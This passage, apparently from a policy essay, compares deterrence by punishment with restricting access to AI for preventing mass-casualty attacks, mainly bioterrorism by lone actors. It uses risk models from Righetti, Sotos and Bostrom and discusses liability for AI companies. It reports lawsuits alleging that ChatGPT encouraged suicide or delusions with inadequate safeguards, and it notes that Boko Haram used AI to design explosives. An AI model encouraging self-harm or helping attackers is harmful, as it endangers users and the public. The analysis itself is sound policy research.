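The FBI uses a broader definition, which covers any attempt to kill people with a gun in a populated place, however many die. It counted 160 such incidents between 2000 and 2013, and 64 of them (40%) ended with the attacker's suicide. That share is lower than the Violence Project's 69% partly because it leaves out attackers who meant to die but were arrested, and those whom the police killed.

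These figures don't measure the share of potential attackers whom punishment can't deter, because they leave out anyone who considered an attack but gave up the idea for fear of prison. Suppose 100 people want to carry out a shooting, and 10 of them are suicidal. If the threat of prison stops 85 of the other 90, 15 attacks take place and two-thirds of the attackers are suicidal, even though the threat prevented most of the attacks. The threat of punishment can therefore be working even when a high share of attackers are suicidal. But a high share does suggest that harsher sentences would achieve little more, because in this example they could affect only the five remaining attackers who want to live.

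An attacker who wants to be known may count arrest and trial as part of the gain. Anders Breivik, who killed 77 people in Norway in 2011, surrendered to the police and used his trial to promote his political manifesto. A longer trial or a more notorious prison would hardly have deterred him. But an attacker who wants fame may be deterred by the prospect of not getting it. After the Christchurch shootings of 2019, New Zealand's prime minister refused to say the gunman's name. If governments and the media did this consistently, they could reduce what the next attacker expects to gain, although nobody knows how many attacks this would prevent.

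Someone in an acute crisis may not weigh the likely punishment against the expected gain at all. Becker says his approach doesn't assume perfect knowledge or lightning-fast calculation, so a person need not be calm to respond to a threat. But they do have to consider the consequences and give them some weight, and in a crisis they may give very little to the prospect of a trial a year away. Such a person is more likely to pick up a gun already in the house than to finish a project that takes months.

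Other attackers think the probability of being caught, p, is close to zero. Kaczynski and the sender of the 2001 anthrax letters hid their identities. An attacker like this would hold back if he believed the police would find him, but it is hard to convince him of that, especially when the type of attack is so rare that the police have no record of solving it.

### Can terrorists be deterred?

American officials and scholars have often said that terrorists cannot be deterred. President George W. Bush's 2002 security strategy declared that traditional deterrence "will not work against a terrorist enemy". Sin (2024) points out in *Conceptualizing Deterrence of Terrorism in the Era of Strategic Competition* that much of the writing on the subject began as a reaction to the attacks of 11 September 2001. The writers had few similar attacks on which to test the claim. Trager and Zagorcheva think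 the claim is wrong and reply to three arguments for it: that terrorists are irrational, that they care too much about their cause to fear punishment, and that nobody knows where to find them.

On the first, they argue that terrorist groups usually rank their goals and choose methods that serve them. Deterrence requires only that what a group stands to gain or lose has enough influence on what it does. But they add that this isn't necessarily true of every individual who engages in terrorism. That concession matters a lot for lone actors, because an unstable person acting alone has no group leaders to restrain or redirect him.

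They consider motivation the most serious difficulty. They answer in part that an attack requires many people, some of whom are less motivated than the bomber. A financier with a business and a family may stop sending money if governments show that they will find and punish people like him. States that sponsor terrorism have even more to lose.

Deterrence also depends on timing. Someone who would die for an attack that was sure to succeed may not start one that will probably fail. Suppose he counts a successful attack as a gain of 100 and arrest beforehand as a loss of 50. On the day of the attack, he has a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of arrest, so his expected gain of 90 outweighs his expected loss of 5 and he goes ahead. At the beginning of a long plan, he may have a 10% chance of success and a 60% chance of arrest. His expected loss of 30 then outweighs his expected gain of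 10, and he doesn't start. This also applies to lone attackers who want to die in the attack, because arrest during their preparations would mean years in prison and no attack. So the shares of mass shooters who were suicidal probably overstate how many people the threat of punishment couldn't deter at any stage. But the threat of early arrest works only if the attacker believes someone might notice him, and many shooters have needed little preparation that anyone would see.

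Governments can also deter a group by threatening its political aims. Trager and Zagorcheva describe how Israel failed to break the Lebanese movement Hezbollah by force in 1996, then reached an agreement under which Hezbollah would not attack targets inside Israel and Israel would not attack Lebanese civilians. They judged that the agreement had generally limited the conflict up to the time they wrote. It broke down within months of their writing, when Israel and Hezbollah went to war in July 2006 and Hezbollah fired thousands of rockets into northern Israel. Even so, Hezbollah had shown partial restraint for ten years, which is more than one would expect from an enemy that could not be deterred at all. For the Philippines, Trager and Zagorcheva recommend meeting some of the Moro Islamic Liberation Front's demands and threatening to withdraw these concessions if the group helps al-Qaida.

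Such bargains work only if the state has something to offer. Trager and Zagorcheva accept that deterrence is impossible when a group is extremely motivated and wants exactly the opposite of what the state wants. Among the United States' opponents, they put only parts of al-Qaida in that category. A lone actor who wants to kill as many strangers as possible seems to belong there too, because he has no financier to frighten and no local cause that a government could help or hinder.

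This leaves deterrence by denial, which Trager and Zagorcheva think can work on every type of group. Al-Qaida bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania in 1998 partly because they were less secure than American buildings in the Middle East. Critics treat this as evidence that protecting buildings is futile, since the attackers went elsewhere. Trager and Zagorcheva reply that protection forced the attackers to accept a less valuable target, which made terrorism less rewarding. That is a fair point, but the bombings killed more than 200 people, so the embassies were not much less valuable to the attackers.

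Trager and Zagorcheva argue that states can deter terrorists without finding them all. They point out that police deter many ordinary criminals without catching every one, and that a state can set back a group's political aims without locating its members. The first point holds for individuals with moderate motives, but the second again assumes a group with a political programme.

### States and rogue actors

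*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) recommends deterrence for some threats and denial of capabilities for others. States would deter rivals from seeking dominance in AI by threatening to sabotage any project that came too close to it. Nonproliferation measures like those for nuclear material would deny capabilities to terrorists and other rogue actors. Governments would track advanced AI chips and help companies protect their models from theft, and the companies would prevent malicious use, much as DNA suppliers screen orders for dangerous sequences.

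The two halves of this strategy overlap. A state that expects rivals to sabotage its project may hold back because it expects to fail, which is deterrence by denial. Hendrycks and colleagues also count small pariah states among the rogue actors. Those states have territory, leaders and money that others can threaten, so on Trager and Zagorcheva's argument they should be among the easier actors to deter. Terrorist groups vary, since some have backers or political aims that a government can put at risk. The case for relying on denial is strongest for lone actors, who lack most of what makes groups deterrable.

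Trager and Zagorcheva's evidence also comes from groups that mostly had limited goals and used conventional weapons. It shows that "undeterrable" is often too strong a word, but it gives little reason to rely on deterrence against an individual with a biological weapon. A government that restricts access doesn't have to decide in advance who is undeterrable, and it can still threaten punishment to deter everyone else.

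### Punishing the supplier

An AI company that unwittingly helps an attacker is in some ways like Trager and Zagorcheva's financier. It has money and a known address, and it doesn't share the attacker's aims. Shavell's remedies for people who can't pay include vicarious liability, where someone with a degree of control over them pays instead. A company that runs a model on its own computers has that kind of control, because it can refuse requests. If courts made it pay for attacks that its model assisted, it would have a reason to add filters, check who its customers are or withhold a dangerous model. The threat of punishment would then lead the company to restrict the attacker's access.

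In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, and other families later sued too. The families allege that ChatGPT encouraged suicide or delusions and that its safeguards were inadequate. OpenAI denies liability. Within weeks of the first suit, it announced parental controls and a system for estimating users' ages.

Age-based protections are a form of access restriction. If the families win, or OpenAI settles to avoid losing, the company may well restrict more of what ChatGPT does for people who seem young or at risk. The families' claims are still only allegations. Companies also add safeguards to protect their reputation or because their staff think it right, so we can't tell how much the threat of lawsuits has contributed. The suits mainly concern harm to users, so they would not determine whether a company must pay for a mass attack by one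 of its users.

A court hearing a liability case against an AI company would have to decide whether the company's model caused the harm. Shavell explains that liability should cover only losses a party caused, because broader liability would discourage useful activity. The company could argue that the attacker would have found the same help in a library or from a rival's model. The court would then have to judge how much the model added to what the attacker could have done without it, known as uplift, which would be hard to establish for one attacker after the event.

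The legal rule also matters. Under a negligence rule, a company pays only if it took less care than the court thinks it should have. Shavell shows that this rule can produce the right level of care but too much of the activity, because a careful company pays nothing for the harm that remains. Such a company might install every standard safeguard and still release a model too dangerous for public use. Under strict liability, the company pays for the harm even if it was careful, so it would have to consider whether to release the model at all. But strict liability could also make the company too restrictive. If customers pay only part of what a useful answer is worth to them while the company bears the full cost of a harmful one, it will refuse many questions it should answer.

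Liability is harder to apply to open-weight models. Their developers can't withdraw a copy that someone has downloaded, and may never learn who used it. Investigators might not find out which model an attacker used, so the developer could escape liability. A developer in another country may be beyond the court's reach. The threat of liability could still influence a developer's decision about whether to release a model.

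Even the richest company can lose no more than it is worth. American regulators value preventing one death at a little over $10 million when they assess safety rules. At that value, an attack that killed 1,000 people would do about $10 billion of harm, which a few of the largest AI companies could pay. An epidemic that killed a million would do about $10 trillion of harm, more than any company is worth. A company facing that risk has the same weak incentive to prevent harm as the small firm in Shavell's problem, because once it is bankrupt, it loses nothing more if more people die. His argument for regulating before harm occurs therefore applies to suppliers as well as attackers in the case of the worst attacks.

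## Do obstacles stop people who are planning an attack?

An AI company that refuses dangerous requests puts an obstacle in an attacker's way, but he can wait, look for a way around it or choose another weapon. In suicide prevention, obstacles work because many crises are short, people often prefer a particular method, and any method they switch to may be less lethal. None of these reasons obviously applies to someone who has spent months planning to kill strangers.

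### How long attackers prepare

*Bombing Alone* (Gill, Horgan and Deckert, 2014) studied the backgrounds and earlier behaviour of 119 lone-actor terrorists. *Lone Actor Terrorist Attack Planning and Preparation* (Schuurman, Bakker and colleagues, 2018) took the best-documented of those cases, added 12 others and worked out when each of the 55 people began preparing. On average, their planning and preparation started months or even years before the attack or arrest. At least 71% had some kind of plan, and only 11% acted spontaneously, for example on coming across a suitable target. Choosing well-documented cases probably makes plots look longer than they usually are, because longer planning leaves more evidence. Gill's review of the research, *Lone-actor terrorism*, agrees that such attacks are rarely impulsive but adds that "things may be changing".

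Shooters without a political cause seem to take less time. Silver, Simons and Craun (2018), in *A Study of the Pre-Attack Behaviors of Active Shooters*, used police files on 63 of the 160 shootings in the FBI's earlier count. They separated planning, which included deciding to attack and choosing targets, from preparing, which meant getting the gun, ammunition or other equipment. Where they could establish the time, 77% of the shooters had planned for a week or longer and 46% had prepared for that long. Four took less than a day to plan and prepare. Silver and colleagues left out shootings that began as something else, such as a fight that got out of hand, and they could date the start of planning in only 34 cases.

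A delay of a few days might outlast a suicidal crisis, but it would probably stop few of these shooters. Many of them seem to have planned for longer than they prepared, so someone who had to wait a week for a gun could often have ordered it a week earlier. A restriction on sales would also have come too late for the 35% who already owned the gun they used. It could most easily have affected the 40% who bought a gun legally for the attack.

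### How many give up?

An obstacle that adds months of work is a different matter, because attackers may run out of patience. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the research organisation GovAI, tries to estimate how quickly that happens. He starts with people who would spend at least a month trying to make a biological weapon and asks how many would carry on for longer. His best guess is that about half drop out each time the effort doubles. As a formula, the share still willing after t months is

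S(t) = t^(−k), with k = 1

This gives the shares in his table to within about a percentage point:

| Months of effort | Share still willing | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | – |
| 3 | 32% | 20% to 60% |
| 6 | 16% | 7% to 40% |
| 12 | 8% | 2% to 30% |
| 24 | 4% | 1% to 20% |

Righetti had to estimate the curve from several sources because nobody has observed a large number of people giving up on biological weapons. His colleague Rose Hadshar read public accounts of 13 plots involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and 14 lone-actor plots, mostly with explosives, and judged how many months each had taken. At least 23% of the first group and 7% of the second lasted a year. Righetti also guessed how much effort went into each behaviour that Gill and colleagues had recorded, such as taking firearms training for the attack. He then surveyed biosecurity specialists and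 forecasters with strong records, whose typical answer was that 5% to 8% would last a year.

As a sanity check, Righetti looked at how long people stick to diets, New Year's resolutions and online courses. In one clinical study of dieting, 44% of the participants were still taking part after six months. He acknowledges that dieters are a poor model for terrorists and gives these comparisons little weight.

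The methods produced fairly similar results, and Righetti interpreted the data from Gill and colleagues before he saw the survey results, so they didn't influence his interpretation. But the specialists probably had many of the same famous cases in mind, which makes the agreement weaker evidence than it would otherwise be.

The case studies could also overstate or understate how persistent attackers are. People who try for a month and then lose interest seldom come to anyone's attention, which makes attackers look more persistent than they are. But police cut many of the plots short, and others presumably ended because the attacker was ready, so a short plot doesn't show that the attacker would have given up if it had taken longer. Righetti also cites research on American lone actors, 80% of whom went more than a year between their first preparatory act and their arrest, compared with his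 figure of 8%. It's unclear how much they did towards an attack in that time.

### What delay can do, and how AI could undo it

If Righetti's curve is roughly right, doubling the length of a project removes about half of the people who would have finished it, whether it goes from three months to six or from one year to two. A fixed delay does much less against a long project, so an obstacle has to multiply the work to stop many patient attackers. One extra month would stop half of the people who would have finished a one-month project, but only about 8% of those who would have finished a twelve-month project.

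AI could do the opposite. Suppose a weapon takes a year to make without help, and 100 people are willing to spend at least a month on it. About 8 of them would last the year. If AI cut the work to three months, about 32 would last, even though nobody had become more patient or more violent. The size of this increase depends on k, for which Righetti gives a 90% range of 0.5 to 1.55. Across that range, the number who last would grow by a factor of between two and nearly nine. A restriction that brought the work back to a year would stop these additional people from finishing.

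People who keep working long enough can still fail, so Righetti includes the chance of success in a made-up example. Of ten people, eight stop after one month and two stop after three. One month allows a single attempt with a 10% chance of success, and three months allow enough attempts to raise the chance to 50%. The expected number of successes is 1.8 (8 × 10% + 2 × 50%). If AI lets everyone fit three months of attempts into one, all ten have a 50% chance and the expected number rises to 5.

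The example also shows that an obstacle that only discourages the impatient prevents fewer attacks than the number of dropouts suggests, because the people who drop out first were the least likely to succeed. In Righetti's survey, the median respondent gave a science or engineering graduate a 0.8% chance of synthesising a virus after three months of trying and a 7% chance after a year. On the survey's figures, the few people who would work for at least a year account for 63% of the expected successes. By the same reasoning, AI would increase the danger most if it let novices succeed within three to six months, because more of them would keep trying for that long. Righetti points out that this would take a very capable system.

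An attacker's patience probably changes with how the work is going. Schuurman and colleagues argue that people can't stay motivated to attack unless they believe they can carry out the attack. This part of their argument is mostly theory, though it fits what we know of ordinary projects. If they're right, an AI model that fixes each failure would both shorten the work and keep the attacker from getting discouraged, while a model that refuses might leave him stuck and discouraged. A longer project also gives other people more time to notice. About a quarter of the 55 lone actors had told someone specifically what they intended to do.

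### Do attackers care which weapon they use?

Amodei says the best objection to his own warning is that the people AI would help most may not want a biological weapon. He grants that such an attack could easily infect the attacker, is hard to aim at particular people and doesn't suit the military-style fantasies of many violent individuals. It would also require patience, because the work would take months even with AI help.

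He thinks this is "very flimsy protection". Even a very rare motive has to occur only once for someone to attempt an attack. Disturbed people's motives can change for no reason, and ideological terrorists are often patient, as the 11 September hijackers were. Advances in biology might also make attacks more selective, which would remove one reason for avoiding them.

Righetti estimates that about two-thirds of those who start would stop within three months, which gives some support to the point about patience. But AI could reduce the need for patience, so the objection will increasingly depend on what attackers want.

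Most people who plan attacks choose ordinary weapons. Of the lone actors that Schuurman and colleagues studied, 62% chose firearms and 44% tried to make explosives, with some doing both. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* (2026), a paper for the Washington think tank CSIS, Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian report that guns and several types of bomb accounted for more than 80% of all terrorist attacks in the past decade. They explain that groups prefer cheap, reliable methods because a new type of bomb that doesn't go off wastes scarce money and embarrasses the group, and testing it beforehand gives the police more chances to find out. Most groups also have supporters whom they don't want to infect with a biological weapon.

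Simple weapons can also be deadlier in practice. Peter Bergen compares Omar Mateen with Bruce Ivins in the counterterrorism journal CTC Sentinel (2026). Mateen, who had no training from any terrorist group, killed 49 people with semi-automatic weapons in an Orlando nightclub in 2016. Ivins, one of the leading biological weapons researchers in the United States, was suspected of sending the anthrax letters, which killed five people.

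This is good evidence that attackers choose what works, but it doesn't show that they are attached to a particular weapon the way the bridge survivors were attached to the Golden Gate. Someone who uses a gun because it is easy and reliable may consider another weapon once that becomes easy and reliable too. Byman and Subrahmanian also describe terrorists as capable adopters of technology that is already in wide use. The preference for simple weapons may therefore last only as long as the alternatives stay difficult, and access restriction is meant to keep them difficult.

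Groups that already use AI have applied it to familiar weapons. Bergen describes a study by Antonia Juelich, who interviewed 27 former members of Nigeria's Boko Haram and found that the group had used AI to plan attacks and design explosives. None of this involved weapons of mass destruction.

The argument from reliability is also weaker for the people Amodei worries about. CSIS makes an exception for cults and for nihilistic individuals who want mass death more than political change, because they have no supporters to protect. Some individuals also pursue exotic weapons despite poor prospects. Righetti cites a database of 82 attempts by individuals to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Of these, 48 involved biological agents, and in ten of those cases the individual obtained one. Bergen lists Islamist plots involving the poison ricin in Britain, Germany and India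 between 2003 and 2025, but the plotters never managed to use it. These numbers are small for the whole world, but they show that some people who lack the skill still want such weapons.

### Aum Shinrikyo's change of weapon

A determined group can respond to an obstacle by switching weapons, as Aum Shinrikyo did. According to CTC Sentinel, the cult had tens of thousands of followers and hundreds of millions of dollars, and it had recruited scientists. Righetti notes that its members failed several times to produce biological agents such as anthrax, then gave up and made sarin, the nerve gas they used in Tokyo.

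The science was too hard for the cult's members, but no law or company blocked their biological work. Righetti cites a suggestion that they lacked a practical skill that took a trained researcher six months to learn in a leading laboratory. The case is therefore evidence about obstacles in general, and only indirectly about restrictions. It also suggests that a restriction on AI would have to withhold hands-on knowledge, which the cultists lacked despite having money, time and a strong motive. An AI adviser might have supplied some of it.

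In the terms used for suicide methods, the cult switched completely (s = 1). Whether its failure with biological agents saved lives depends on h, here the deaths from the substitute divided by the deaths the original weapon would have caused. A successful anthrax release in a city might have killed many more than the 14 people who died in the subway, but the release might also have failed, so we can only guess at h. If the original weapon had been a contagious agent that caused an epidemic, h would be far smaller.

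A lone actor who gives up on a biological weapon may also switch, most likely to a gun or a homemade bomb. If he does, the restriction won't have prevented an attack, but it may have prevented most of the deaths, because even the worst lone gunmen have killed dozens of people, while an epidemic could kill millions.

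## How should the two policies be compared when one attack could kill many?

No lone attacker is known to have started an epidemic, so the two policies can't be compared on their record against such attacks. A comparison has to begin with estimates of how many people could start an epidemic and how likely each of them is to try.

### How a small yearly risk adds up

If N people are able to carry out an attack, and each has a probability p of doing so in a given year, the expected number of attacks a year is

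λ = N × p

Suppose 100,000 people could start an epidemic, and each has a one-in-ten-million chance of doing so in any year. Then λ is 0.01, or one attack a century on average. If attackers act independently and λ stays the same, the chance of at least one attack within t years is

1 − e^(−λt)

That comes to a 1% chance in one year, about 10% in ten years and 39% in fifty. If AI raised the number of capable people to a million, λ would be 0.1 and the fifty-year chance would be over 99%.

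Access restriction mainly lowers N, and deterrence lowers p. Halving either has the same effect on λ, but deterrence can't push p below the level set by people whom no punishment would deter. A restriction could in principle cut N by a factor of a thousand, although other sources of help may prevent this in practice.

A policy can also prevent many attacks without much reducing the chance of at least one. When λ is 0.01, halving it cuts the chance of an attack within fifty years from 39% to 22%. When λ is 0.1, halving it cuts that chance only from 99% to 92%, although the expected number of attacks falls from five to two and a half. This second reduction would save two and a half million lives if each attack killed a million people, but would achieve very little if the first attack ended civilisation.

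The formula assumes that one attack doesn't make another more likely, but terrorism tends to come in waves. Righetti notes that jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 in the 2010s. Suppose attacks average one a decade but always come in threes. Waves then come once every 30 years on average, and the chance of at least one attack in a given decade is 28%, compared with 63% if attacks were independent and came at the same average rate. A decade without attacks is therefore weaker evidence that the danger is low.

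### When one attacker is enough

Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, applied this arithmetic to the worst case. Sotos, a physician, was trying to explain why we see no sign of civilisations on other planets. In his model, E people or groups each have the means to end civilisation, and each has a probability P of using it in a given year. The chance that civilisation survives for y years is

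(1 − P)^(E × y)

and the median survival time is about 0.7/(E × P) years.

To gauge how large E could become, he counted the people who had published research on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015, and found about 1.56 million names, roughly 180,000 of them on at least five papers. He accepts that far fewer people are engineering organisms today, and uses the count to show how many already have relevant skills. If new discoveries gave 10,000 people the means, and each had a one-in-ten-million chance of using it in a year, civilisation would have a 1% chance of ending within ten years and a median survival time of 700 years. He also imagines hospitals employing a million people to engineer viruses as treatments. The ten-year risk would stay at or below 1% only if each employee had less than a one-in-a-billion chance of misusing the skill in a year.

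Sotos has no measurement of P, and his survival times depend on it as much as on E. He also assumes that the first attempt always succeeds and that near misses change nothing, though a failed attack would probably lead governments to tighten controls. His model allows for defences, which reduce E, but he argues that they would have to be ready before an attack and cover many possible agents.

He describes his survival times as a best case for any given average P, because differences between people can only shorten them. That is correct, but uncertainty about the average has the opposite effect. Suppose the rate of attacks is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10% a year. The chance of an attack within fifty years is then either 5% or 99%, which averages 52%. Putting the average rate of about 5% into the formula instead gives 92%. A single best guess can therefore greatly overstate the long-run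 danger when the rate is uncertain.

The model also treats all capable people as equally capable. *Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) instead assumes that an attacker must complete a series of steps and that powerful actors are more likely to succeed at each. Suppose there are 1,000 amateurs for every expert team, and that an amateur has a 30% chance of completing each step and a team 90%. If an attack takes ten steps, a successful attacker is almost certainly an expert team, because an amateur's chance of completing all ten is about six in a million. If it takes three steps, the amateurs together would carry out about 37 times as many successful attacks as the team, on average.

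On this model, the danger shifts towards amateurs when AI removes steps, and towards people with other resources when a restriction puts those steps back. Montague (2023) points out that Sandberg and Nelson's conclusion could fail if one step is much harder than the rest. If amateurs needed AI for that step, withholding help with it alone could stop most of them, which would strengthen the case for access restriction.

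### Bostrom's apocalyptic residual

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the best-known argument that deterrence fails once mass destruction becomes easy. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he imagines that physicists had discovered how to make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. He thinks many cities would be destroyed, because some people in any large population would use such a bomb out of hatred, delusion, greed or curiosity. He calls the people who would act destructively even if they would suffer greatly for it the "apocalyptic residual", and finds it plausible that they make up more than one person in a million, or more than 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. Deterrence would be inadequate even if the police caught all of them, because they would already have destroyed the cities.

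Bostrom supports access restriction only in part. He considers restricting materials a great way to reduce some threats, but useless if the ingredients are already everywhere, like glass and batteries. He expects censorship to delay attacks at best, since other people will rediscover the secret. His general solution is interdiction by a state that can watch everyone closely enough to stop an attack during its preparation. In one version, everybody wears a device with cameras and microphones, and AI monitors the recordings for suspicious activity. He calculates that at $140 per person a year, this would cost less than 1% of world output.

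He acknowledges that such surveillance could entrench a despotic government, and he does not decide whether it would be worth having. He also suggests narrower measures that restrict means, such as having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of letting anyone buy the machines that make it.

He estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce the risk of devastation by only about 5% to 10%, because we don't know how destructive the technology would be. A simple version of the reasoning gives a similar figure. Suppose devastation could take anything from one attacker to 10,000, with each factor of ten equally likely. That range spans four factors of ten. Halving the number of attackers covers only about 0.3 of a factor of ten, so the risk falls by 0.3/4, or about 7.5 percentage points. Removing 99% of attackers covers two factors of ten and lowers the risk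 by 50 points.

Bostrom makes this point about changing people's motives, but it also applies to a policy that stops half of the attackers by restricting access. In his scenario, a policy has to cut the number of attackers to a small fraction to do much good. Deterrence can't do that if a large share of them can't be deterred. A restriction could, but only if very few people got around it.

In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too heavily on governance. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues instead that bioterrorism has been rare mainly because it was technically difficult, and that many people would want to cause a catastrophe if they could. Bostrom's figure of one in a million can't settle this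 disagreement because it is a judgement, not a count. Making a virus is much harder than wiring a battery to a piece of metal, so the conditions under which Bostrom thinks restriction is useless don't yet hold in biology.

### Perfect deterrence against imperfect restriction

The following comparison is an original illustration with invented numbers. Suppose attackers who cannot be deterred account for a share u of expected deaths. A perfect threat of punishment would stop all other attackers, so that share would remain.

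Now suppose an access restriction blocks people who account for a share r of the risk. As in the formula for suicide methods, a share s of them switch to a substitute that is h times as deadly. The restriction leaves

1 − r(1 − sh)

so it does better than perfect deterrence when

r(1 − sh) > 1 − u

The table uses u = 0.5 and r = 0.8. The last column multiplies the two results, which is correct if undeterrable attackers are no harder to block and no more likely to switch than others.

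| What blocked attackers do | Risk left by perfect deterrence | Risk left by restriction | Risk left by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% switch to something half as deadly (s = 0.3, h = 0.5) | 50% | 32% | 16% |
| 60% switch to something equally deadly (s = 0.6, h = 1) | 50% | 68% | 34% |
| All switch to something that kills very few by comparison (s = 1, h ≈ 0) | 50% | 20% | 10% |

With these values of u and r, restriction does better as long as sh is below 0.375. The kind of substitute matters a great deal, because h is almost zero for someone who gives up on an epidemic and uses a gun but about 1 for someone who gets the same instructions from another AI model. For the worst weapons, sh is therefore roughly the share of blocked people who find equally good help elsewhere, and people who turn to simpler weapons hardly affect it.

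People whom punishment can't deter may also be the most determined to find that help. Suppose that 60% of them switch and nobody else does, which keeps the overall share at 30%, and that the substitute is half as deadly. Restriction alone still leaves 32% of the risk, but the two policies together leave 22% instead of 16%, because deterrence has already removed the people whom restriction stops most easily. If the undeterrable also find substitutes that are 90% as deadly, restriction alone leaves 42%.

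On the other hand, it is generous to assume that the threat of punishment stops everyone it could in principle deter. If it stopped only half of them, 75% of the risk would remain, and restriction would do better in all three rows. Existing penalties have probably already deterred many of the people they could, so u is likely to be well above 0.5 for any further increase in punishment.

### Righetti's estimate for epidemics

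Righetti's estimate of attackers' persistence suggested that about half give up each time the effort doubles. He uses it in a wider model of attacks in which an individual or a very small group makes a known virus and causes an epidemic. The model multiplies six factors. Arrows in the table show how the factors change if AI passes two thresholds, and no arrow means no change.

| Factor | Biologists with a laboratory PhD | Science and engineering graduates | Other people |
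|---|---|---|---|
| A: people with enough money to try | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| L: share who could make a virus in a laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| O: share of those who would also succeed outside ideal conditions | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| R: people per million who would try in a year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| E: chance that a release becomes an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% |
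| D: deaths in an epidemic | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |

O measures operational success, which includes getting the materials, setting up a working laboratory and avoiding the police. Righetti describes O in his summary table as the share who would be caught or stopped, but his totals make sense only if it is the share who succeed.

For the biologists, 150,000 × 20% × 65% × 0.3 per million gives about 0.006 attacks a year. The other two groups bring the total to about 0.008, and a fifth of those attacks would become epidemics. The chance of an epidemic is therefore about 0.16% a year, close to the 0.15% Righetti gets by running the model many times with different values for each factor.

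A model passes the first threshold if, in a randomised trial, it enables an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make an influenza virus within three months. It passes the second if it helps graduates write an attack plan that a panel of judges scores at seven out of nine. Teams using only the internet scored 3.5 in a 2023 study. Righetti leaves O unchanged because he expects AI's help with planning to be cancelled out by its bringing in people who are less capable to begin with.

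If AI passed both thresholds and nobody took further precautions, the yearly chance of an epidemic would rise to about 1.0%. The chance of at least one epidemic over 20 years would rise from 3% to about 19%. In Righetti's central estimate, expected deaths would rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. If AI could also help discover more dangerous viruses, the yearly chance of an epidemic would be 1.3%. Expected deaths would then be 52,000 a year, mainly because each epidemic would kill more people.

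These figures are very uncertain. Righetti's 90% range is 0.02% to 1.4% a year for the baseline and 0.15% to 13% with AI. Six specialists and five forecasters with strong records reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their median was 0.1% a year for the baseline (0.01% to 1%) and 0.6% with AI (0.1% to 3.3%), with expected deaths rising from 2,000 to 8,000. The reviewers had read a draft of his reasoning, which may have moved their estimates closer to his.

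The ratio between the two scenarios is less uncertain than either figure, because most of the doubtful factors appear in both. The risk rises about sevenfold in Righetti's estimate and sixfold in the reviewers', although the six specialists taken alone expected only a threefold rise. The ratio matters more than the level of risk for comparing policies, but deciding how much to spend depends on the level, which Righetti's figures may understate. His 2,000 deaths a year is the median of his simulated results. The mean, which cost-benefit analysis usually uses, would be about four times as high if the results follow the lopsided (lognormal) distribution he uses for many of his factors.

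R is the weakest factor. Righetti bases it partly on a judgement that about two people in 30 years might have tried to cause an epidemic if they had been able to, and partly on comparisons with rare crimes such as attempts to assassinate American presidents. Some respondents to a larger survey gave estimates thousands of times higher than his, but he suspects they misread the question. Failed and abandoned attempts often go unrecorded, so the true number could be well above what the public record suggests.

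### Which factor each policy changes

Deterrence by punishment lowers R. Restricting access to AI mainly lowers L, or stops it from rising. It may also lower R through deterrence by denial, if Righetti is right to assume that more people will try when they know AI makes success more likely. Policing and checks on buyers of DNA lower O, and withholding help with discovering new viruses keeps E and D from rising. Neither restricting AI nor threatening punishment changes the number of people with a degree and some savings.

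A restriction on AI can remove only the risk that AI adds, which is 0.9 of the 1.05 percentage points in Righetti's model. The original 0.15 would remain even if the restriction worked perfectly. Deterrence acts on the whole 1.05. With the earlier illustrative numbers, perfect deterrence would reduce the yearly chance of an epidemic to 0.53%. Restriction would reduce it to 0.44% if 30% of blocked people found a substitute half as good, and to 0.76% if 60% found one just as good. With these numbers, a restriction would have to remove more than about 58% of the added risk to do better than perfect deterrence.

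The two policies also suit different people. On Righetti's central values, biologists with PhDs account for about three-quarters of the risk without AI. With AI, their share falls to about a fifth, and science and engineering graduates account for about three-fifths. Biologists with PhDs need AI least and usually have careers to lose, so deterrence suits them better than restriction does, although it failed to deter Ivins, if he did send the anthrax letters. Graduates who know little biology depend much more on help that a company can withhold. The case for restricting AI therefore grows stronger as it enables more people without expertise to carry out an attack, but the threat of punishment would still be needed for experts.

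The factors multiply, so the policies can reinforce each other. Righetti finds that, with everything else at its baseline, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year if L rises to 10% for science and engineering graduates, and below 33,000 if R rises to one per million. If both rise, expected deaths exceed 100,000. By the same logic, halving each of L, O and R would cut the risk to an eighth. *Anticipating Biological Risk*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, recommends layering safeguards across several steps in this way. The gain would be smaller if the same capable people got past every layer.

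Lone actors are also only part of the danger. In *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, Mauroni quotes Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Cassidy Nelson, who argue that work on AI and biology is "overly focused" on the lone virus terrorist and leaves states and terrorist groups under-examined. Righetti chose lone actors because AI seems likely to add most to their abilities, and he says the other threats need separate analysis. But this choice also makes restriction look better compared with deterrence, because states can often make a virus without AI's help and are easier to threaten.

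## How much does AI now add to what one person can do?

Righetti's estimate of the yearly risk of an epidemic rises about sevenfold if AI passes two thresholds, so the case for restricting access depends on how much AI helps. To assess this uplift, researchers test what models know, run trials of what people can do with a model's help, and study attacks in which someone used one.

A model can do well on a test without adding much to what a beginner can do. It may pass a cookery exam that most chefs would fail, but a beginner who follows its advice may still burn the dinner. If the dinner turns out well, he might have managed it with a recipe book instead.

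### What the models know

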